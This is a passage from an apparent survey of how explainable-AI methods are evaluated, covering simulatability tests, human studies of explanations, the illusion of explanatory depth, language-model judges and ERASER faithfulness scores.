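A gain can still be misleading if the explanation gives away the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation is that such runners are likely to be exhausted, and "exhaustion" is one of the choices. A reader can pick that choice without learning anything else about the model.

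Leakage is common even in explanations written by people. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of these explanations leak the answer for a set of common-sense questions, and about 97 percent for a set of tasks that ask how two sentences relate. They don't treat leakage as a fault, since a good reason for an answer will often reveal the answer. They want to find out whether the rest of the explanation helps too.

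Their correction has three steps. A reader first tries to predict the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input, and an item counts as leaking if the reader succeeds. The researchers then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items. Finally, they average the two gains with equal weight:

corrected gain = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items).

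Suppose that 80 of 100 items have explanations that give away the answer, and the gain on those items is 15 points. The other 20 items show no gain. The raw gain is (80 × 15 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 12 points. The corrected gain averages the two groups equally, so it is (15 + 0) / 2 = 7.5 points.

The correction reduces the reward for leakage but doesn't remove it. In this example, the corrected gain is still well above zero, even though the entire gain comes from items that leak. It would be clearer to report both gains, 15 for the leaking items and 0 for the rest. Equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on the smaller group. Each of the 20 non-leaking items counts four times as much as each leaking item. If 97 percent of items leaked, each non-leaking item would count about 32 times as much, and a few odd items could change the result.

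The correction can still reveal problems that raw accuracy doesn't show. Hase and colleagues used the language model T5 as the reader. T5 correctly predicted 93.7 percent of outputs on the sentence pairs when given one generator's explanations, but the corrected gain was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the reader.

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's outputs but, like inference equivariance, it doesn't test whether they know how the model produces those outputs. People can also predict outputs on a fixed set of inputs without knowing which parts of an input matter.

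### Predicting what would change the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, a participant sees an input, an output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have got the loan approved is asking the same question.

In a later version, participants predict the output for an edited or related input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a language model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

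To run such a test, researchers collect an explanation and write new inputs for which the explanation implies a definite answer. People predict the model's answers, and the researchers compare those predictions with the model's actual answers. Leakage matters less here, because an explanation that reveals the answer about dolphins doesn't reveal the answer about starfish. But if the model gives the same answer to most of the new inputs, participants can do well by repeating the original one. The comparison group should therefore see the original question and answer without the explanation.

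This task tests whether people know what the output depends on. It doesn't test whether they know the steps between input and output, and it covers only the changes that researchers thought of. It can also favour vague explanations. For example, "Dolphins swim because they are dolphins" implies nothing about whether starfish swim. A test restricted to inputs where the explanation implies an answer would exclude starfish, so the explanation wouldn't be penalised for failing to cover them.

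Longer outputs are also harder to test because nobody can predict their exact wording. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the 2024 Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not in what words. The test therefore has to score content. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarises this work as finding that explanations help more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

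### Finding errors and making decisions

Researchers can also show people a model's output and see whether they notice when it is wrong. This tests whether people know where the model's method fails, which doctors and auditors often need to know. But it also tests knowledge of the subject. An estate agent may recognise an absurd price without knowing how the model calculated it. Participants also need to see correct outputs, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

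In the fourth task, people make a decision with the model's output as advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a given percentage. One group had no help, another saw an AI's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with an explanation. The simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time, so participants could match that accuracy, and possibly beat the group without help, just by copying it. The useful comparison is between the two groups that saw the recommendation, since only one of them had explanations.

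Better decisions are often the purpose of an explanation, but they are indirect evidence of understanding. Participants may improve because they learn when to trust the AI, or because the explanation teaches them about food. They may also understand the explanation but ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people have to pay attention to an AI to predict its output, but can choose whether to do so when making their own decisions. The researchers gave separate participants a prediction task with the same photographs to see whether this easier test could replace the decision task.

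### Clear models and apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) compared how people simulated a model, followed its advice and corrected its mistakes. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms. For others, it used eight. Some participants in each group saw the model's coefficients, which the researchers call a clear model, and the rest saw only the predicted price, a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for every apartment but one, so for the other apartments,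 differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-fact model is simple enough to use by hand. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. This works reasonably well for ordinary apartments but not when there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the model predicts

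3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The second and third bathrooms account for $700,000 of that.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones, the last two of which were unusual. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price.

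Participants with the clear two-fact model were significantly better at guessing its predictions than the other groups. Showing the coefficients didn't help when there were eight of them. In an unplanned analysis, the group with the clear eight-fact model did worst.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On the ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it closely. Those with the clear two-fact model followed it no more closely than those with the eight-fact black box (p = 0.5). On the apartment with three bathrooms, participants with clear models stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those with black boxes (p = 0.003). On the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the prediction, and people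 with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with a model.

The other experiments changed the prices, the order of the questions and the information on the screen.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Simulating the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Best with the clear two-fact model | No significant difference | Worse with clear models |
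| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Best with the clear two-fact model | No significant difference | Worse with clear models |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated prices before seeing a model | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with clear models, but only without the warning |

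The third experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people moved their estimates towards the model's prediction. If someone first says $800,000, the model predicts $1 million and the person changes their estimate to $900,000, they have moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the clear two-fact model and the eight-fact black box. It also did not matter whether the researchers described the advice as coming from a model or from a human expert.

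Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why clear models had made it harder for participants to correct the model's mistakes in the first two experiments. Participants might have been so focused on the coefficients that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Those who could simulate the model well had also just written down a price close to its inflated prediction, which might have influenced their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants instead had their own earlier estimate in front of them.

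The fourth experiment removed the step where participants guess the model's prediction. The harm returned, so that step can't be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between clear models and black boxes was no longer significant. This is consistent with coefficients distracting people, but the researchers didn't measure distraction. Seeing how the model arrived at a price could also make the price more convincing, and a warning might counter that too.

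The effect on error correction is therefore real in some conditions, but it depends on the procedure. The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee, so careful answers earned them nothing extra. They also used only one kind of model for one kind of decision. But the result is enough to show that simulation can't be treated as a general test of usefulness. In the first two experiments, a researcher who measured only simulation would have recommended the clear two-fact model, while one who measured only error correction would have recommended a black box.

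### Heat maps for huskies, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) avoided leakage by hiding the explanations during the test. They studied feature attribution for image classifiers, in which a heat map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's classifications and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted how the model would classify seven new images without heat maps. To succeed, they had to learn a rule from the examples that also worked for new images.

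Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so practice with one method couldn't improve results with another. A control group saw heat maps made without the model, which marked eye-catching parts of the image. This checked whether any heat map would help by making people look more carefully.

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people. About 240 people who passed the screening took part in each of three tasks, with about 30 in each of eight groups: one for each of six methods, one for the control and one without heat maps. They divided accuracy with heat maps by accuracy without them and called the result utility, so a utility of 1 means no benefit. The accuracies below are averages over the three rounds.

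| Task | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with the best method | Utility of the best method | Utility of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% (Saliency) | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Utility is a ratio, so it depends on the starting point. A 10-point rise from 20 to 30 percent gives a utility of 1.5, while one from 80 to 90 percent gives about 1.13. It's safer to compare methods within a task than between tasks.

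In the first task, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this. The model misclassified half of the images, so recognising the animal did not help. Three of the six methods were significantly better than no heat map. In the second task, participants had to learn how the model distinguished two families of leaves that untrained people can't easily tell apart. Three methods helped here too, but only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both tasks. Saliency was among the weakest methods in the first task and among the best in the second.

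No method helped with the foxes, where half of the images were again ones the model got wrong. Each group had about 30 people, who gave 21 test answers each. If the answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 2.8 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than five points. It was unlikely to miss a benefit as large as Grad-CAM's for the huskies.

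Colin and colleagues tried to explain the failure. Neither a standard faithfulness score nor the complexity of the heat maps explained it, and in the two tasks where heat maps helped, the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. A heat map can highlight a fox's ears, but it can't show whether the model is responding to their shape, size or colour. This account is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, and the fox task differed from the others in other ways too.

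The researchers also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is mixed, since the control scored slightly below 1 in two tasks and slightly above 1 for the leaves. The control is more useful for ruling out extra attention as the only reason for Grad-CAM's success, because uninformative heat maps gave almost no benefit.

### Newer studies of language models

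The experiments with apartments and heat maps are several years old, and their models predicted a price or one of two labels. Language models produce open-ended text and often explain themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies forward simulation to these self-explanations. People predict a model's behaviour without its explanations in one phase and with them in another, and language models do the same task as judges. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which the same participants did both phases and always saw the explanations in the second, because practice could account for some of the improvement. A group that gets no explanations in either phase would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

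*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether people understand how a model uses its written reasoning, which prediction tests leave out. Participants read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and judge which earlier steps influenced a later one. Their judgements differed systematically from the influences that actually operated while the model was generating the text. People who fail this test have misunderstood how the model uses its reasoning. Passing is necessary for understanding the process but not sufficient, because someone who passed would still not know what happens inside the network between one sentence and the next.

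Other recent studies ask participants for opinions rather than predictions. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), for example, participants rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model lower than summaries of that reasoning.

Much of the newer work replaces people with language models, because studies with people are hard to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to predict another model's answers, first without an explanation and then with one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses five AI readers for counterfactual tests. Although these tasks resemble ones for people, they are functionally grounded evaluations in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, and they need the same validation as other proxies, such as a count of nodes.

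### How many papers test explanations with people?

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often researchers test explainability with people. The researchers searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase that suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253 papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254.

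The figure is probably too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed experiments that authors mention only in the main text. It also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The second set of words didn't include "study" or "participant", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 200 participants" would not qualify unless it also contained one of the required phrases. The search also left out workshop papers and papers not in English.

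For example, the 2018 abstract by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mentions interpretable machine learning and 3,800 participants, and the abstract by Buçinca and colleagues describes two online experiments and an in-person study, but neither contains any of the required phrases about people. If Scopus holds the same versions of these abstracts, both papers would count towards the 18,254 but not the 128.

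Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, did search for "user study" and "participant". They found 97 papers with studies of people in five years of just nine conferences. Several of those conferences specialise in how people use computers, so they have an unusually high share of such studies. Still, it seems unlikely that the whole of Scopus contains only 128 such papers over a decade.

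Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the share would still be only 7 percent. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated explanations with users. The two surveys counted different kinds of paper, so neither figure corrects the other. Most papers on explainable AI probably don't test their explanations with people, but 0.7 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

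Cost explains only part of this. Experiments with doctors are expensive, but Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and estimated that evaluating one method cost about $50 per task. Not all studies with people test understanding. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare an explanation with an obviously worse one. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, of which 25 measured understanding through a task such as forward simulation. Explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on measured understanding.

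## Do ratings, simpler tasks and stand-in readers predict what people can do?

Asking people whether they understand a model costs less than testing them, a short prediction task costs less than a realistic decision task, and having a language model play the reader costs even less. A cheaper measure is a good substitute if it would lead researchers to the same conclusion as the more expensive one. Buçinca and colleagues checked this for ratings and prediction tasks by comparing both with a decision task in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs.

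### Two ways to explain a plate of food

The AI in these experiments was a simulation, so the researchers could choose its mistakes and explanations. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and participants had to reason inductively to work out what the meals had in common. The other kind listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, so that participants could reason deductively from general knowledge, such as that bacon is fatty. Either kind could reveal a mistake, as when one list named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

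In the prediction task, 183 people saw 24 meals, each with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the same meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations got examples as explanations for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

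| | Prediction task, examples | Prediction task, ingredients | Decision task, examples | Decision task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct responses when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the examples more than the ingredient lists, and preferred them, when they had to predict the AI's answer, but the reverse was true when they had to make the decision. The differences in trust were statistically significant but small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

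In the prediction task, participants correctly predicted the AI's answers 64 percent of the time with either explanation. They could have scored 75 percent without the explanations by always predicting the true answer, since they could see the true fat content and the AI was right 75 percent of the time.

In the decision task, the type of explanation made a significant difference only when the AI was wrong. Participants then gave the right answer 63 percent of the time with examples and 48 percent with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, they scored 78 percent with examples and 81 percent with ingredient lists. People preferred the ingredient lists even though they accepted more wrong recommendations with them.

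Schuff and colleagues summarise this experiment as showing that people performed significantly better with the aid they liked less. That is true only for the questions the AI got wrong. Since the AI was right three times out of four, the overall accuracies were almost equal:

examples: 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 ≈ 74 percent

ingredients: 0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48 ≈ 73 percent.

If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the ingredient lists would do better once the AI was right more than about 83 percent of the time. Which explanation is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a missed mistake is.

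The 15-point difference is also based on few answers, because each participant saw only about three mistakes with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

They conclude that prediction tasks may not predict the results of real decisions. The evidence is good for ratings, since people's preferences reversed between the tasks. It is weaker for performance, because neither task showed an overall difference between the explanations, and the results diverged only on the AI's mistakes. The ratings from the prediction task favoured the examples, which did help people catch mistakes in the decision task. But this is weak evidence that such ratings are useful, since a useless measure would pick the better of two explanations half the time.

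### Effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding but had to study them, while those in the decision task could accept the recommendation. They may also have thought an AI was more competent when its explanation looked demanding. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure mental demand in the decision task. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the prediction task showed the true fat content.

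In a smaller study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying what they were thinking. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which is closer to the results of the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use explanations, may change how they use them. The sample is too small to be sure, since coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as eight to three about 23 percent of the time, and graduate students may differ from online workers.

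The experiment also can't show how well people work with current language models, because it used an older, simulated food classifier. Participants with the AI's recommendations were right 72 percent of the time, against 46 percent for those without help, and explanations raised accuracy from 68 to 74 percent. But even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone. In 2020 Buçinca and colleagues described mounting evidence that people working with an AI often did worse than the AI by itself. The finding about ratings may last longer, because it concerns how well people judge their own performance. The paper cites earlier work by Green and Chen in which more confident people performed worse.

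### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

After each meal in the decision task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." Those who saw explanations gave an average rating of 3.84 out of 5. Those who saw only recommendations gave nearly as high a rating, 3.67, although they had almost no way of knowing how the AI had reached them.

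In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

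People rated their understanding of something lower after they tried to explain it. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as the names of capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. This matters for interpretability because understanding how a model reaches its answer means understanding a mechanism.

In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) also found the illusion for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. They tested whether power makes the illusion worse, and found that it made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

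The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the second rating is also a person's opinion of their own understanding. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Trying to explain something may therefore lower people's confidence in general, as well as show them particular gaps in what they know. The second rating is probably more realistic than the first, but it cannot replace a test.

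The wording of the question may be part of the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not to learn about radio waves. Similarly, a participant who agrees that they understand an AI may only mean that they know how to use its recommendations. A survey could ask about each kind of understanding separately, although people might still overrate both.

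Another cause may be that people count information they can easily look up as knowledge they already have. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives using a search engine and asking an AI questions as examples, and predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to access. If so, an explanation on the screen could raise a reader's sense of understanding before they read it.

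### Satisfying explanations in science

Scientists can have the same problem. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is a kind of confidence, and that hindsight strengthens it. Trout supposes that the ancient physician Galen found it very satisfying to attribute melancholy to black bile. Darwin called his explanation of the origin of species satisfactory too. The feeling can accompany both false and true explanations, and Trout considers it neither necessary nor sufficient for a good one.

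A feeling that is sometimes wrong can still be evidence, but the evidence is weak if bad explanations often produce it too. Suppose that 80 percent of good explanations feel right to readers and 60 percent of bad ones do. If half of all explanations are good, one that feels right is good with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 percent.

The feeling has raised the probability that the explanation is good by only seven points. If one explanation in ten is good, the same feeling raises that probability from 10 to about 13 percent.

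Trout also quotes the physicist Jean Perrin, who was confident in the existence of molecules because very different methods of measurement gave the same values. Perrin felt wonder at this agreement, but other scientists could check the agreement itself.

The philosopher Henk de Regt disagrees with Trout about the value of understanding. De Regt defends a pragmatic idea of understanding that he considers relevant to knowledge, while Trout wants an objective account of explanation. But according to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. On either view, a test of these abilities is better evidence of understanding than a rating.

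In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen explains why the feeling can do harm. People can't investigate everything, so they take a sense of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough about a question, and keep going if they are confused. If an explanation feels clearer than it should, its reader will stop before finding the flaws. Someone who wants to mislead people has an advantage, because they can make an explanation as clear as they like without having to make it accurate.

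Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling and rely on prediction and testing. Nguyen accepts that this may be right for long projects in science, but points out that people making everyday decisions don't have time for it. They need a quick way to decide when to stop investigating, and it is reasonable for them to use clarity, even though this leaves them vulnerable. Both positions seem right in their own settings. A doctor with a model's recommendation and a few minutes often has no time to test an explanation, which makes it more important that researchers comparing explanations, who do have time, test them beforehand.

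Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis. It fits well with an experiment, cited by Schuff and colleagues, in which Scharrer and colleagues gave members of the public easy or difficult scientific arguments. The easy ones left readers more convinced and less aware of the limits of their knowledge.

Nguyen also thinks numbers can have this false clarity. The Human Development Index, for example, reduces a country's quality of life to one number and ranks countries by it. A single score for an explanation method could have the same appeal, and researchers who see a clear winner on a leaderboard may stop asking what the score measures.

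### Explanations with no content

People are more likely to grant a request if it comes with a justification, even one that contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether this also happens with software. Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype that recommended food with no explanations, real explanations, or "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but provide none. Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those produced by real ones.

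The study is too small to show that the two had the same effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had ten people. A comparison between two such groups would miss about half the time a true difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The result is a good reason to include a group with empty explanations in larger studies. Without such a group, researchers can't tell whether trust rose because of an explanation's content or because there was an explanation at all.

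False explanations don't always increase people's reliance on an AI. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with help from an AI. Some saw "bogus" explanations that were plausible but not faithful. Fewer participants followed the AI in this group than in the group that saw no explanation, and people tended to go with their own intuition. This is compatible with the findings of Eiband and colleagues, who report how much people said they trusted the system rather than what they did. Bogus explanations also give readers something specific to disagree with, unlike empty ones.

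Whether an explanation makes sense to people can also affect how accurate they think a system is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier whose explanations either did or did not make sense to humans. People significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when the explanations made less sense, regardless of the accuracy they had seen while using it. So if a model gets the right answer in a strange way, a faithful explanation will probably lower people's opinion of it, while a more familiar but false one might not.

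Hiding a model's faults can have a much larger effect. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that Buçinca and colleagues cite, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias. A researcher who ranked these explanations by trust would have chosen the misleading ones.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful if researchers treat them as measures of opinion. Schuff and colleagues argue that a helpful explanation does no good if people dislike the system and won't use it, so good explanations have to combine or balance perceived and actual help. They also cite a follow-up study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found a trade-off between how highly people rated explainable systems and how well they performed with them.

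Sometimes researchers want to measure people's experience itself, such as whether a system is tiring or frustrating, and only the user can report that. Rong and colleagues treat usability and trust as separate categories from understanding, and list standard questionnaires for them, such as the NASA-TLX scale for workload and the System Usability Scale. Studies that use the same questionnaire are easier to compare than studies that each invent their own questions. A good usability score doesn't show that users understand the model, but a developer may want one for other reasons.

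A higher trust rating isn't always better, because the aim is for people to accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. People can trust an AI so much that they accept its mistakes, or so little that they reject good advice. The average trust rating of 3.68 for the ingredient lists doesn't show which problem people had. The accuracies show that accepting mistakes was the bigger problem, since people followed the AI's correct recommendations 81 percent of the time but rejected its wrong ones only 48 percent of the time.

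Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance. Together they can reveal problems that neither shows alone. If people perform well with an explanation but dislike it, designers can try to present the same information in a less demanding way. An explanation that people like but perform badly with is more worrying, because they are unlikely to complain about it.

### When a language model takes the reader's place

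Language models can stand in for people by predicting another model's outputs, rating explanations, or making decisions as simulated participants. Rong and colleagues suggest using models to simulate people as a cheaper form of evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues, who are sceptical of this trend, quote an earlier claim that ChatGPT might already be better than crowd workers at annotating text.

In a study of explanations, a language model that notices mistakes most people would miss is a worse substitute for people, because researchers want to know how people respond. Its greater accuracy is an advantage when researchers only want correct labels.

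If a model stands in for human readers, its gains from explanations must agree with theirs. Suppose people predict 60 percent of outputs correctly without an explanation, 75 percent with explanation A and 65 percent with explanation B. A language model predicts 90 percent without an explanation, 92 percent with A and 94 percent with B. The model is more accurate than people in every condition, but its results rank B above A, the reverse of the human ranking. It also has little room to improve from 90 percent, so a useful explanation could appear to do almost nothing.

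An explanation method might help people and stand-in models equally on average but mislead them on different questions. Researchers who want to know which explanations are dangerous need a stand-in that fails on the same questions as people.

### Judges and human ratings

Early studies of language models as judges mostly checked whether the models' ratings correlated with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues use the SummEval benchmark to show how hard such correlations are to interpret. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. Later researchers gave language models different instructions. One group used a scale from 1 to 3 with its own definition of fluency. Another kept the original definition but described the lowest rating as "disfluency", a term for a speech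 disorder. A third asked models to choose the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10, without defining fluency.

If the models and annotators received different instructions, their ratings can correlate without measuring the same thing, or fail to correlate even though the model judges well. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations that found inconsistent definitions and vague instructions. They also cite evidence that the correlation between automatic and human ratings can be artificially high when people are very uncertain about their labels.

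Language models may also fail to follow good instructions. Work that Chehbouni and colleagues cite found that models often depart from the given definition of a criterion and mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. Mixing up qualities is a failure of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not respond to qualities it isn't supposed to measure. Researchers could test for this by rewriting an explanation in worse prose without changing its claims. The model's clarity score should fall, but its accuracy score should stay the same.

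Even a judge that agrees well with human ratings may not predict how people perform. Let r₁ be the correlation between the judge and human ratings, and r₂ the correlation between human ratings and human performance. The correlation between the judge and performance must then lie between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If r₁ is 0.8 and r₂ is 0.3, this range runs from −0.33 to 0.81. The judge's scores could predict performance well, or they could tend to be higher for explanations that make people perform worse. The only way to find out is to compare the scores directly with performance.

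### Simulated participants

Simulating a whole participant is harder still, because people don't always read what they are given. Buçinca and colleagues think their results depended on participants choosing how much effort to spend on the explanations. A language model receives the explanation as part of its input, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to save effort as people do. If it writes out its reasoning before it decides, it may be more like the eleven people who thought aloud than the online participants who only made a choice. A useful simulation would have to reproduce both the reversal in preferences between the two tasks and people's failure to notice some of the AI's mistakes.

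A model standing in for human readers would also have to reproduce the differences between people. Running one language model 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how that model responds, but it does not give 1,000 independent participants. The average may have tiny error bars and still be far from the human average. Schuff and colleagues cite studies in which the effect of an explanation depended on the reader's knowledge of the subject and willingness to think hard. Researchers who simulate experts and beginners should therefore check each simulated group against real experts or beginners.

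The most direct way to check whether language models can stand in for human readers is to give both the same explanations, questions and instructions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* allows this comparison because people and language models both do its prediction task.

A convincing check also needs enough explanation methods. A stand-in that ranked three methods at random would match the human order one time in six, but with five methods it would match only one time in 120. The methods should include some that people find convincing but that make them perform worse, because a stand-in that has only learned what people like will judge those wrongly.

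## Do scores for highlighted inputs measure faithfulness?

Many scores for explanations involve no human or simulated reader. Researchers delete the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important, record how the model's output changes, and treat the change as a measure of faithfulness.

### Deleting words from a film review

For text, feature attribution gives each word a number, and readers usually see the words with the highest numbers highlighted. Suppose a model labels the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with a probability of 70 percent, and an attribution method highlights "like" and "great".

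The two best-known scores come from ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for explanations of text models:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text.

The review comes from Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues' *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). In their version, confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4 without the explanation's words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the model's confidence on "like great" is 0.65, sufficiency is 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05. Higher is better for both scores as defined here. DeYoung and colleagues reverse the subtraction for sufficiency, so in many papers a low sufficiency is good.

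Some researchers add the two scores together. The confidence on the full text then cancels out:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words − confidence on the remaining words.

For the review, this gives 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25. For a given label, the combined score depends only on the model's outputs for two fragments, "like great" and "I this movie. The acting is", and nobody would use the model on either of them.

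### When the scores disagree

The two scores can also favour opposite explanations. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident that "Not a dull moment. Great fun." is positive. One explanation highlights "great" and another highlights "not", with these invented results:

| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Confidence on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
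| not | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Comprehensiveness favours "not", because the review sounds much worse without it. Sufficiency favours "great", which is enough for a positive label by itself.

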